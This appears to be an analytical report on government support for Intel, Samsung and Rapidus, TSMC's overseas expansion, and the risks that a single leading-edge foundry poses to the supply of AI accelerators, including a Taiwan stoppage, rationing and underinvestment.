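In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares, which Intel described as a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. The money came from awards that Intel had already won. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip plants. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department. Price and Liedtke (2025), writing for the Associated Press, put the total at $11.1 billion because they counted $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received.

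Intel therefore got no additional public money. It gave up shares that President Trump valued at about $11 billion for awards it had expected to receive without giving up equity. But the money came sooner, and the government dropped its rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or take a share of the profits. Those changes had some value to Intel, which had warned a month earlier that it might abandon its 14A node.

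Court documents suggest that Intel's board was reluctant to sell. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays a WIRED report on them. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won improvements, including immediate release of the grants.

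The documents come from a lawsuit that Intel shareholder Richard Paisner filed in Delaware in April 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026). A judge will hear the case on December 10. Intel said when it announced the deal that a court or Congress might find it void. If that happened, Intel might recover the shares but face the old grant conditions again, or have to return money.

The government has little formal control over Intel through its stake and cannot order the company to build 14A. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters.

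The government also received a five-year warrant to buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell control of its fabs to TSMC, which would be one direct route to a monopoly. But it also penalizes spinning off the foundry, even though a spin-off could reassure customers who don't want to hand their designs to a competitor. The warrant would not stop Intel from leaving the leading edge, because Intel could keep the whole foundry and cancel its next node.

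The cost of triggering the warrant rises with Intel's share price. In *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, Phillips (2026) valued the government's shares at $61 billion at their record close in June 2026 and at about $24 billion in early November. The November value works out to about $55 a share, and at that price the warrant would transfer roughly $8 billion from other shareholders to the government. The holding is still worth 2.7 times what the government paid, but it is now a smaller fraction of the company because Intel has since sold many more shares to other investors.

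### SoftBank and Nvidia

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, announced a $2 billion purchase of Intel shares at $23 each a few days before the government's deal. Nvidia announced a $5 billion purchase at $23.28 a share in September 2025. Unlike the government's purchase, these brought Intel money it would not otherwise have had, enough to pay for about a third of its minimum capital spending for 2026.

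Neither investment included a foundry order. Nvidia and Intel agreed to develop server processors for Nvidia's AI systems and PC processors that combine Intel's cores with Nvidia's graphics chiplets. This could bring more work to Intel's fabs, but Nvidia did not agree to move production of its accelerators from TSMC. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had tested Intel's 18A process and then stopped. In September 2026, Nvidia was one of eight companies evaluating Intel's 14A process, which put it at the same stage as companies that own no Intel shares.

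Nvidia's investment is better evidence of confidence in Intel as a business than in its foundry. A failed accelerator would cost Nvidia far more than $5 billion, so Nvidia could reasonably buy the shares without trusting Intel to make its main product.

### The CHIPS Act awards

The US government offered all three chipmakers CHIPS Act grants in 2024. The table compares each company's final grant with one year of its capital spending. The comparison is rough because the government planned to pay each grant over several years as the company reached agreed milestones.

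| Company | First offer | Final award | Compared with yearly capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Up to $8.5 billion | $7.9 billion | About 40% of its 2026 minimum |
| TSMC | Up to $6.6 billion | Up to $6.6 billion | About 10% of its 2026 budget |
| Samsung | Up to $6.4 billion | Up to $4.745 billion | 40% to 120% of estimated spending at Taylor |

Intel's $7.9 billion excludes the Secure Enclave program. Including it brings Intel's awards to about 55% of a year's capital spending. Samsung's figure is a range because the earlier estimates for its plant in Taylor, Texas, run from $4 billion to $12 billion a year.

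Samsung's award fell by 26% between the offer and the final agreement, a cut Tom's Hardware attributes to the project's narrower scope. Reports put the cost of the full Taylor campus at around $44 billion, and the part tied to US funding at just over $37 billion. The cut is weak evidence of whether officials preferred Intel, since the grant was still about 13% of the smaller project's cost, while TSMC's was about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to invest in Arizona. Texas added about $250 million for Samsung in September 2025.

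The tax credit for investment in American chip plants is probably worth more than the grants. Congress raised it from 25% to 35% in 2025. If Samsung's whole $37 billion investment at Taylor qualified at the higher rate, the company would receive about $13 billion, nearly three times its grant. Any chipmaker that builds in the United States can claim the credit, except those with certain ties to countries such as China, and the amount rises with investment. The credit therefore lowers Intel's costs without giving it an advantage over TSMC.

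Under the 2025 law, companies must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. The deadline may help explain why TSMC broke ground on a new phase in Arizona in December and why Samsung planned to start its second Taylor fab by the end of the year.

### Tariffs on imported chips

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. The department began investigating semiconductors in April 2025, and a 25% tariff on some advanced chips took effect in January 2026.

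The tariff covers very little of what AI companies buy. It applies only to logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, and to some products containing them (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). It has seven exceptions, including one for US data centers. Hsiao (2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*) found that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with almost no duty paid. A full 25% duty on them would have come to about $36 billion.

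A Commerce Department review that could end the data center exemption was due on July 1, but the department had not published it by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large data center operators, estimated that removing the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year. Its members would pay much of the duty, so it has an incentive to estimate high.

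Officials have repeatedly promised a wider tariff. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported in September that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was planning a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described the plan as a broad tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reported that in early December Trump threatened companies that don't build in the country with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

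| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips | In force since January |
| Exemption for US data centers | Under review, with no announced end |
| Broad tariff on chips | Promised but not imposed |
| Additional duties of up to 25% on South Korean goods | Proposed, with chips excluded |
| Tariffs of up to 300% on companies that don't build in America | Threatened |

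The proposed duties on South Korean goods come from a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative named chips as an example of excess capacity but left them out of the duties because they already fall under Section 232.

Trade agreements with Taiwan and South Korea set out how a broad US tariff might apply to TSMC and Samsung. Under the agreement announced with Taiwan in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building a new US chip plant could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. After it finished the plant, the limit would fall to 1.5 times the new capacity. For example, a plant planned for 20,000 wafers a month would allow duty-free imports of 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. TSMC could keep the higher allowance for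 longer by starting more plants.

In a November 2025 agreement, the United States promised South Korea chip tariff terms no less favorable than those it might later offer to a trading partner that sells it at least as many chips as South Korea does. Taiwan fits that description, so Samsung can probably expect terms similar to Taiwan's.

A tariff that spared Intel and not TSMC could give buyers a powerful incentive to switch to Intel. A 25% tariff on a $30,000 accelerator would be $7,500, roughly ten times the $730 of TSMC silicon in the earlier cost example for a large, repairable chip. Many buyers would accept mediocre yields to avoid paying that. But under the exemptions officials have described, TSMC could avoid most of the duty by building in Arizona, so the tariff would mainly encourage TSMC to expand there and would give buyers little extra reason to switch.

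### TSMC's American expansion

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $65 billion in 2024 to $165 billion in 2025 and $265 billion in 2026. iClarified's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona Chip Facilities* (2026) dates the latest increase to July. The CHIPS Act grant is only 2.5% of the new total, so it cannot explain much of the expansion. Tariff threats, the tax credit and demand from American customers are more likely reasons.

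The total came into dispute on December 4, when TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, and Trump broke ground on the fifth phase. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a new $100 billion pledge that would bring the total to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that it had already mentioned the $100 billion in July and that the official total was still $265 billion, but a White House official repeated the higher figure (凤凰网, *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资*, 2026). TSMC's own figure is the better one to use, and it matches the $265 billion that *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) gave the week before the ceremony.

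The campus is to have 12 plants for making and packaging chips, and a research center. The White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) is about this project, not Intel. US policy has aimed mainly at getting leading-edge chips made in America, whichever company makes them. It can succeed even as the world becomes more dependent on TSMC.

### South Korea's support for Samsung

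South Korea supports its chipmakers mainly through tax credits and cheap loans. In February 2025 its parliament raised the tax credit for large companies' investment in chip plants from 15% to 20%. Two months later the government expanded its support package for the industry to 33 trillion won, about $23 billion.

Little of this help is specific to Samsung's foundry. The tax credit also applies to memory plants, which currently earn Samsung much more. If Samsung invests 10 trillion won in memory, it gets the same 2 trillion won credit as it would for a foundry. The credit therefore gives Samsung no reason to reverse its decision to switch planned foundry capacity to DRAM.

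South Korea would almost certainly try to keep Samsung from collapsing, because the company is so important to the economy. But Samsung could close its leading-edge foundry and remain a very profitable memory maker. A government that only wanted to protect jobs and exports might not object, especially if the fabs switched to memory.

### Rapidus

Rapidus is the clearest test of whether a government can create another leading-edge supplier. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 with only 7.3 billion yen, about $50 million at 150 yen to the dollar. By 2025 the Japanese government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen ($11 billion), and it planned to raise its support to about 2.9 trillion yen ($19 billion) by fiscal 2027, which is roughly what TSMC spends on plants and equipment in four months.

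Rapidus's technology comes from IBM, which demonstrated a 2-nanometer nanosheet chip in 2021. Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's research center in Albany, New York, to learn the process and adapt it for production. IBM sold its chip factories in 2015, so Rapidus could not copy a working commercial 2-nanometer line. It has to work out volume production itself, with a workforce that has never made leading-edge chips together.

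Rapidus started its pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in April 2025. Three months later it announced, without giving a yield, that its first gate-all-around transistors had the expected electrical characteristics. This was a quick start for a company less than three years old, but a test transistor is much easier to make than a processor with billions of transistors.

Rapidus aims for volume production in the second half of the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in March 2028. Even on schedule, it would be about two years behind TSMC's N2. Its first publicly named customers, Tenstorrent and Preferred Networks, design AI chips but buy far fewer than Nvidia or Google. Rapidus hopes to attract such companies by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which it says will deliver finished chips much sooner. That could suit designers who need small numbers of chips quickly, but not buyers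 who need millions.

A rough calculation shows how much public money could help. Rapidus has estimated that it needs about 5 trillion yen ($33 billion) to reach volume production, and has reportedly planned a capacity of about 25,000 wafers a month. The table spreads that cost over five years and adds $5,000 per wafer for materials and labor, as in the earlier example of an empty plant.

| Share of capacity in use | Cost per wafer if Rapidus must recover the full $33 billion | Cost per wafer if the state never asks for its $19 billion back |
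|---|---|---|
| 100% | $27,000 | $14,000 |
| 50% | $49,000 | $24,000 |

Without state support, Rapidus's cost per wafer would be close to TSMC's reported price of $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer, even if its plant were full. With support, Rapidus could cover its costs at that price with the plant half empty. These estimates don't account for yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If Rapidus's yield were half of TSMC's, customers would pay no more than $15,000 per wafer, and even with support Rapidus would need a nearly full plant to cover its costs.

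Taiwan's government provided nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and the Dutch company Philips contributed money and technology. But TSMC began well behind the leading edge and improved its processes over many years with revenue from simpler chips. Rapidus is trying to start at 2 nanometers without such revenue. TSMC's history shows that a state can create a successful foundry, but it is weak evidence that Rapidus's faster route will work.

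### Survival and competitiveness

Public money can keep a loss-making manufacturer going for a long time. Intel's foundry lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its $11.1 billion in government awards would cover almost six quarters of losses at that rate. The US government could afford to pay similar amounts again, if Congress agreed. Now that the government holds Intel shares, it would also face embarrassing losses if Intel failed, which makes a rescue more likely.

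A wealthy state owner is not always enough to keep a chipmaker at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries left the leading edge in 2018, when Abu Dhabi's state investment company owned it, and survived by making older kinds of chip. The same could happen to Intel or Samsung if their governments protected them without requiring them to develop new nodes.

China's SMIC receives public support, and US export controls keep many Chinese chip designers from using TSMC's advanced processes. SMIC therefore gets orders that it might lose in open competition. Intel and Samsung have no such captive market, because their potential customers can still choose TSMC.

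Supporters of US policy could reply that Intel's survival is valuable even without many outside orders, because Intel could open its fabs to other companies if TSMC ran into trouble. The government's stake in Intel, grants and tax credits help preserve that option. They make TSMC less likely to become the sole producer, but do much less to stop it from being the only practical supplier of AI accelerators.

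TSMC's plants in Arizona weaken one of Intel's main selling points, which is that it manufactures in America. A company that wants American-made chips can order them from TSMC and keep its existing design tools and supplier, which is much easier than redesigning a chip for Intel. Intel still has an advantage in location because it already makes 2-nanometer-class chips in Arizona, while TSMC began there with its 4-nanometer process and plans to introduce N2, its 2-nanometer process, later in the decade.

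TSMC's Arizona plants don't help customers who worry about depending on TSMC itself. A failure in a new TSMC process, a price increase or a decision to favor another buyer could affect orders at every TSMC site. Those customers still have a reason to use Intel or Samsung. A customer designing a chip in 2027 wants to know that the foundry will still be making it in 2032, and government support makes it safer to expect that both companies will still be in the business.

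### Whether officials have won customers for Intel

The court documents contain the most direct evidence that officials tried to persuade Intel with the prospect of help with customers. The Commerce Department's lawyer told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. That suggests officials thought they could help Intel get orders, or wanted Intel to think so. It doesn't show that they spoke to any customer or influenced one.

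Public statements of support are even weaker evidence. When Intel announced the government's stake, it published praise from executives including the heads of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but none of them promised an order. Microsoft has since agreed to use Intel's packaging, but that announcement came 15 months later, and TSMC's shortage gave Microsoft an obvious commercial reason to agree. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2025 that the administration had no involvement in Nvidia's partnership with Intel. Huang had some reason to play down political pressure, but the absence of a foundry order is consistent with his account.

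Tesla's contract with Samsung is also hard to credit to officials. US grants helped pay for the plant in Taylor where Samsung will make Tesla's AI6 chip, and the order might have gone elsewhere without the plant. But the subsidy wasn't enough to attract the order, since the grant was in place for months before Tesla signed, while construction at Taylor was stalled for lack of customers.

The only orders the US government has clearly secured for Intel are its own. Through the Secure Enclave program, it pays Intel to make chips for the military, which values a secure American supplier more than a low price. These orders are probably small compared with a large cloud company's, and they don't show that Intel can compete for commercial work.

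Better evidence would be a large buyer choosing Intel even though TSMC had enough capacity for it in Arizona, and naming tariff relief or a government request as a reason. Documents from the Paisner lawsuit could also show whether officials followed up on the hint about customers.

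## What a single supplier would mean for the supply of AI computing power

If Taiwan's chip plants stopped for a year, AI companies would lose most of their supply of new accelerators. That risk comes mainly from the location of TSMC's plants, so TSMC can reduce it by building elsewhere, even with no rival. Rationing, high prices and slow expansion come from depending on one company, and building abroad does much less to ease them. Buyers in 2026 already face long waits and rising prices. A second foundry would help, but it would need the same lithography machines and memory chips as TSMC.

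| Risk | Main cause | Would TSMC plants abroad help? | Would a rival help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical loss (war, blockade, earthquake, power failure) | One place | Yes | Yes, if it is outside Taiwan and customers' designs are ready for it |
| Rationing | One company | Only by adding capacity | Yes, if it has capacity to sell |
| High prices | One company | No | Yes |
| Underinvestment | One company | No | Probably |

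### Where TSMC makes its chips

As of December 2026, all of TSMC's 2- and 3-nanometer chips come from Taiwan. Its only working plant in Arizona uses N4, a 4-nanometer process, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Apple expects more than 100 million chips from that plant in 2026, and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* describes its yields as comparable to Taiwan's.

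The table lists TSMC's main leading-edge plants and projects. Most of the dates come from TSMC's October earnings call, which 张 transcribed.

| Plant | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | Since late 2025, still expanding |
| Tainan, Taiwan, first new plant | 3-nanometer | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, second new plant | 3-nanometer | First half of 2028 |
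| Arizona, first plant | N4 | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second plant | 3-nanometer | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third plant | N2 and A16 | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth and fifth plants | Not announced by plant | No date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second plant | 3-nanometer | 2028 |
| Brazos County, Texas (proposed) | 2-nanometer or newer | 2031 |

TSMC originally planned to start production at its second Arizona plant in 2028. In January it moved the date to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026)), and in October it narrowed the date to the third quarter. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would start arriving at the third plant in September 2027.

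The Texas project is much further off. In October TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, confirmed that a team was surveying sites there. By late November TSMC had filed for local tax breaks on a $22.6 billion campus, according to *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026). In the filing, TSMC budgets most of the equipment spending for 2030.

TSMC's Kumamoto plant would help AI companies indirectly. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's view that the plant would probably serve as a backup. By 2028 TSMC's largest customers should have moved to 2-nanometer chips, so Kumamoto could take over the remaining 3-nanometer orders and free capacity in Taiwan for newer chips.

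Estimates of Taiwan's share vary because they count different chips. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*, written for exporters, puts the island's share of leading-edge manufacturing at more than 90% but does not define "leading-edge". Evertiq published capacity figures for 2023 under two wider definitions, and the trade news site SemiMedia reported a forecast for the United States in 2030.

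| Chips counted | Year | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-nanometer and newer, worldwide | 2023 | 68% | 12% |
| 7-nanometer and newer made with EUV, worldwide | 2023 | Nearly 80% | Not given |
| "Advanced" nodes, worldwide | 2030 | Not given | 28% |
| Below 5 nanometers, Taiwan's economy ministry | 2030 | 85% | 15% |
| Below 5 nanometers, Taiwan's economy ministry | 2036 | 80% | 20% |

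The shares in the ministry's forecast add up to 100% without Samsung's plants in South Korea, so they probably cover only TSMC. The 28% forecast presumably includes Intel's American plants and Samsung's plant in Texas. Both forecasts for 2030 can therefore be right.

TrendForce reported the ministry's figures in February 2026, five months before TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, so the share abroad may grow faster. But TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. In October Wei counted 13 plants to be built there over the next few years and five or six abroad. If they were all the same size, Taiwan would get about 70% of the new capacity. This is a rough estimate because some of the plants are for packaging.

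The US government wants a much larger shift. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expected less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production to move there by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029 (Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026)). TSMC's published schedule is much closer to Lien's estimate than to Lutnick's figure.

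### What Taiwan keeps at home

Taiwan's government restricts which processes TSMC may use abroad. The legal basis is a revised law that requires the economy ministry's approval for large foreign investments and lets the ministry attach conditions, according to heise online's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*. The government first planned an "N minus 1" rule, under which TSMC's foreign plants would stay at least one generation behind its plants in Taiwan.

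Officials have since described a stricter "N minus 2" rule. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, deputy science minister Lin Faa-jeng told legislators that TSMC could take its 1.6-nanometer process abroad only after developing a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometer process in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* that foreign plants might have to stay two to four years behind those in Taiwan, depending on how officials count generations.

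So far, building the plants has taken longer than the rule requires. TSMC began making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan in late 2022 and will start in Arizona nearly five years later. The rule could matter more for A14, the process TSMC plans to introduce in 2028. TSMC expects to use A14 in Arizona eventually but has given no date. At its recent pace of one full node every two to three years, TSMC would have one node newer than A14 in Taiwan by about 2031 and two by about 2034. Lin's example leaves it unclear whether one newer node would be enough to allow A14 production in Arizona or whether the rule would require two.

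The ministry can also slow the expansion by withholding approval. By September 2026 it had approved $44 billion of TSMC's U.S. investment, about a sixth of the $265 billion the company plans to spend in Arizona (Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026)).

Advanced packaging is a more immediate problem. Chips made in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, as the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out in a footnote to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. TSMC aims to offer its main AI packaging technology in Arizona before 2029, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until then, losing Taiwan would also delay accelerators made from Arizona wafers, unless another company could package them.

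TSMC also develops its new processes in Taiwan. When it announced the extra $100 billion for Arizona in July, Taiwan's cabinet promised to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)). TSMC plans a research center in Arizona, but that would not by itself move the engineers who develop each node. Without Taiwan, the foreign plants could probably keep using their existing processes, but the next node would be years late.

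### If Taiwan stopped for a year

A simple example shows how much plants abroad and a rival would each help. Suppose the world's foundries normally make 100 units of leading-edge chips a year, half of them for AI accelerators. The example compares three industries:

- One company makes everything, 95% of it in Taiwan.
- One company makes everything, 70% of it in Taiwan and 30% abroad.
- The company from the first case makes 80 units, still 95% in Taiwan, and a rival makes 20 units elsewhere.

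Taiwan then produces nothing for a year. The company uses all its remaining capacity for accelerators, while the rival keeps making its usual mix because its other customers' chips are already designed for its process. In a normal year, data centers would add 100 accelerators to the 100 they already have, and five would fail.

| | One company, 5% abroad | One company, 30% abroad | One company, 5% abroad, plus a rival |
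|---|---|---|---|
| Output left without Taiwan | 5 | 30 | 24 |
| New accelerators, compared with a normal year | 10% | 60% | 28% |
| Accelerators installed at the end (normally 195) | 105 | 155 | 123 |
| Output left if the company itself stops everywhere | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The last two industries keep similar total output, but the one with 30% abroad gets more than twice as many accelerators. A plant can switch from phone chips to accelerators fairly quickly if both use the same process and the customer has already qualified the accelerator there, but TSMC's customers could not switch to the rival in time. If the rival made almost no large accelerators, as Samsung does today, the third industry would get only 8% of its normal supply, less than the first would get.

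Moving a design to another foundry would probably take 18 months to two years, even for a chip that already works, because the customer must repeat the physical design and the testing. For Tesla's AI5, high-volume production is planned for about a year after Samsung's tape-out, and Tesla had chosen Samsung well in advance. A company that started only after production in Taiwan stopped would compete with other TSMC customers for help from the same engineers.

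A rival becomes more useful in a longer stoppage. In the second year, AI companies could start using its plants and would probably outbid phone makers for much of its capacity. But the rival couldn't expand quickly, since a new fab takes two to three years to build. The best protection for a customer is to have already qualified its chip at both foundries, as Tesla is trying to do with AI5.

The second column is also optimistic for the 2020s. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its 2-nanometer and newer capacity would eventually be in Arizona, but the ministry forecasts only 15% in 2030. The example also assumes that the foreign plants have their own packaging and can run without engineers, spare parts or masks from Taiwan. The Texas filing includes a mask shop, which would remove the dependence on Taiwanese masks.

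The gap in deliveries could last longer than the stoppage. A leading-edge wafer spends several months in the fab, so if the stoppage ruined unfinished wafers, customers would wait months after the restart for the first new chips. TSMC held inventory equal to 82 days of sales in the third quarter of 2026, but much of it is probably unfinished wafers in Taiwan, which would not help in an emergency.

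Accelerators already in data centers would keep running, because they need electricity, cooling and occasional repairs but no further supplies from TSMC. A chip stoppage would therefore do less immediate damage than an oil embargo, because fuel is used up and has to be replaced. In the first column, AI companies end the year with slightly more accelerators than they started with, but little more than half the number they had planned. The share of computing power lost would be larger than the share of chips lost, because the missing chips would have been newer and faster than the average installed chip.

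### Conflict costs and past disruptions

The best-known estimates of the cost of a Taiwan conflict cover far more than AI chips. *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (Bloomberg Economics, 2024) estimates that a war would cost about 10% of the world's economic output in the first year, and a blockade about 5%. These figures include the effects of losing Taiwan's chips, disrupted trade and falling financial markets.

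In *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022), the research firm Rhodium Group instead added up the economic activity that a blockade would put at risk. The total of more than $2 trillion includes up to $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips, but excludes sanctions and any military response. Revenue at risk is also different from lost output, so Rhodium's lower number doesn't contradict Bloomberg's.

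Neither study estimates how much of the damage would come from having a single supplier, which would require comparing the same war with and without a working rival to TSMC. Much of the cost that Bloomberg estimated would remain even if Intel and Samsung could replace every missing chip, because trade with China would still collapse. Both studies also predate most of the AI boom, so they probably understate the share of the cost that would fall on AI companies.

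A blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and can store only a couple of weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas, which generates much of its electricity. In January 2026, with no blockade in place, TSMC's managers said Taiwan's power supply was their first concern when planning for AI demand, according to a summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

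Earthquakes have done much less harm. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had most of its equipment running again within a day and reported a loss of about NT$3 billion after insurance. An earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion. Each loss was less than 1% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter. These events are good evidence that TSMC can handle short interruptions, but little evidence of how it would cope with a stoppage of many months. A stronger earthquake close to Hsinchu or Tainan could do far more damage.

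Some disruptions come from the company rather than from where its plants are. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's plants in several Taiwanese cities, and TSMC first estimated the damage at about 3% of the quarter's revenue. Such a virus could also reach the Arizona plants if they shared software with those in Taiwan. A hidden flaw in a new process could affect every plant that used it. In such cases, capacity abroad might not help at all, as in the last row of the example.

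### Rationing and prices

When TSMC can't fill every order, it has to decide which customers wait. Tsai reported that the wait for 3-nanometer chips had passed a year by June. In January Wei said he had asked cloud companies what was holding them back, and they had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He had asked specifically about electricity, and they said they had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier.

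TSMC talks to its customers' customers and inspects data centers to work out which orders reflect real demand. This is sensible for a company that would be left with idle plants if the orders disappeared, but it means that one company's judgment affects which AI developers can grow. A start-up without a long record or a finished data center may struggle to convince TSMC that its demand is real, and it has few other suppliers to turn to.

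As the sole supplier, TSMC would decide which buyers get leading-edge wafers, including those made at its plants abroad, because the same managers allocate them. A rival with spare capacity could supply buyers that TSMC turned down. That help is limited in 2026 because Samsung's advanced lines in South Korea are reportedly full and Intel is short of wafers for its own processors.

*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported after the October earnings call that people in the supply chain thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly. Advanced wafer prices reportedly rose by around 30% over two years, which fits that account.

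TSMC's gross margin rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. The rise alone is weak evidence of higher prices, although it looks like the result of them. TSMC attributed an earlier rise, in late 2025, to lower costs, a favorable exchange rate and fuller plants. A shortage alone would fill plants, even in a competitive industry.

Higher wafer prices would have little effect on the supply of AI computing power. In the earlier cost example, a large, repairable accelerator chip contained about $730 of TSMC silicon. If TSMC raised its price by 30%, the chip would cost about $220 more, which is less than 1% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Doubling the wafer price would add 2.4%. Companies such as Nvidia would probably absorb most of the increase through lower profits. Waiting an extra year for chips would hurt AI developers much more than the higher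 price.

Without rivals, TSMC could raise its prices further. At present, a very large increase might persuade buyers to pay to redesign their chips for Samsung or Intel, and that possibility restrains TSMC's prices somewhat even if few buyers switch.

### Whether a sole supplier builds too little

Thompson argued in Stratechery in January 2026 that TSMC's caution had caused the chip shortage, and that TSMC could be cautious because it lacked competition. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had set off a surge of investment by cloud companies. New fabs take two to three years to build, so the ones TSMC did not start in those years were not available in 2026.

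The argument is that TSMC would lose more by building too much capacity than by building too little. If it builds too much, it is left with expensive plants and too few orders, which Wei has called a potential "big disaster". If it builds too little, cloud companies lose sales because they don't have enough chips. TSMC loses some sales too, but most of its customers will still be waiting when it has more capacity.

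A hypothetical plant shows how a rival changes the decision. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI demand holds up. TSMC would earn $10 billion from building the plant now if it does and lose $15 billion if it doesn't. The expected profit is:

0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × $15 billion = $5 billion

TSMC could instead wait until it was sure of the demand. If customers had nowhere else to go, it might still earn $7 billion by building later, and it would lose nothing if demand collapsed:

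0.8 × $7 billion = $5.6 billion

TSMC does better by waiting, even though its customers would be much better off with the plant now. If a rival could take most of the orders in the meantime, waiting might earn TSMC only $2 billion when demand held up, or $1.6 billion on average, so TSMC would build at once. Buyers would benefit from both that earlier plant and the plants the rival would add.

Thompson concluded that cloud companies should pay to make Samsung or Intel a real alternative, because the revenue they stood to lose later in the decade was probably far larger than the cost. Thompson also thought companies were more likely to do this than to pay for insurance against a war. But each buyer has an incentive to let the others pay. A company that moves its main product to a weaker foundry takes the whole risk of failure, while every buyer benefits if TSMC responds by building more capacity.

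The memory industry counts against this argument. Three large companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) compete to make memory for AI, yet memory was also scarce and expensive in 2026. Competition doesn't guarantee enough capacity when demand grows faster than expected and plants take years to build. TSMC also had rivals in 2023 and 2024, though they were weak. And if AI spending collapses before 2028, TSMC's caution will seem justified.

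TSMC has responded by investing much more. In January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and it has since raised that budget. It expects to spend significantly more in 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but in April it announced new 3-nanometer plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026)). It has since added another in Tainan and is converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips.

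According to a summary of Thompson's April newsletter in Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), Nvidia used to take over capacity that Apple no longer needed. Nvidia's Rubin now needs more capacity than Apple will free up, so the new plants would mainly serve Nvidia. The summary also reports that Thompson sees a clear change in TSMC's attitude to AI demand.

In October Wei told analysts that TSMC did not intend to leave any business to competitors, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026). The statement partly supports Thompson, since it suggests that TSMC considers the risk of losing orders. Intel had committed to volume production of 14A three months earlier, and Samsung was attracting more interest. But demand for AI chips had also grown, which would have been reason enough to build more capacity.

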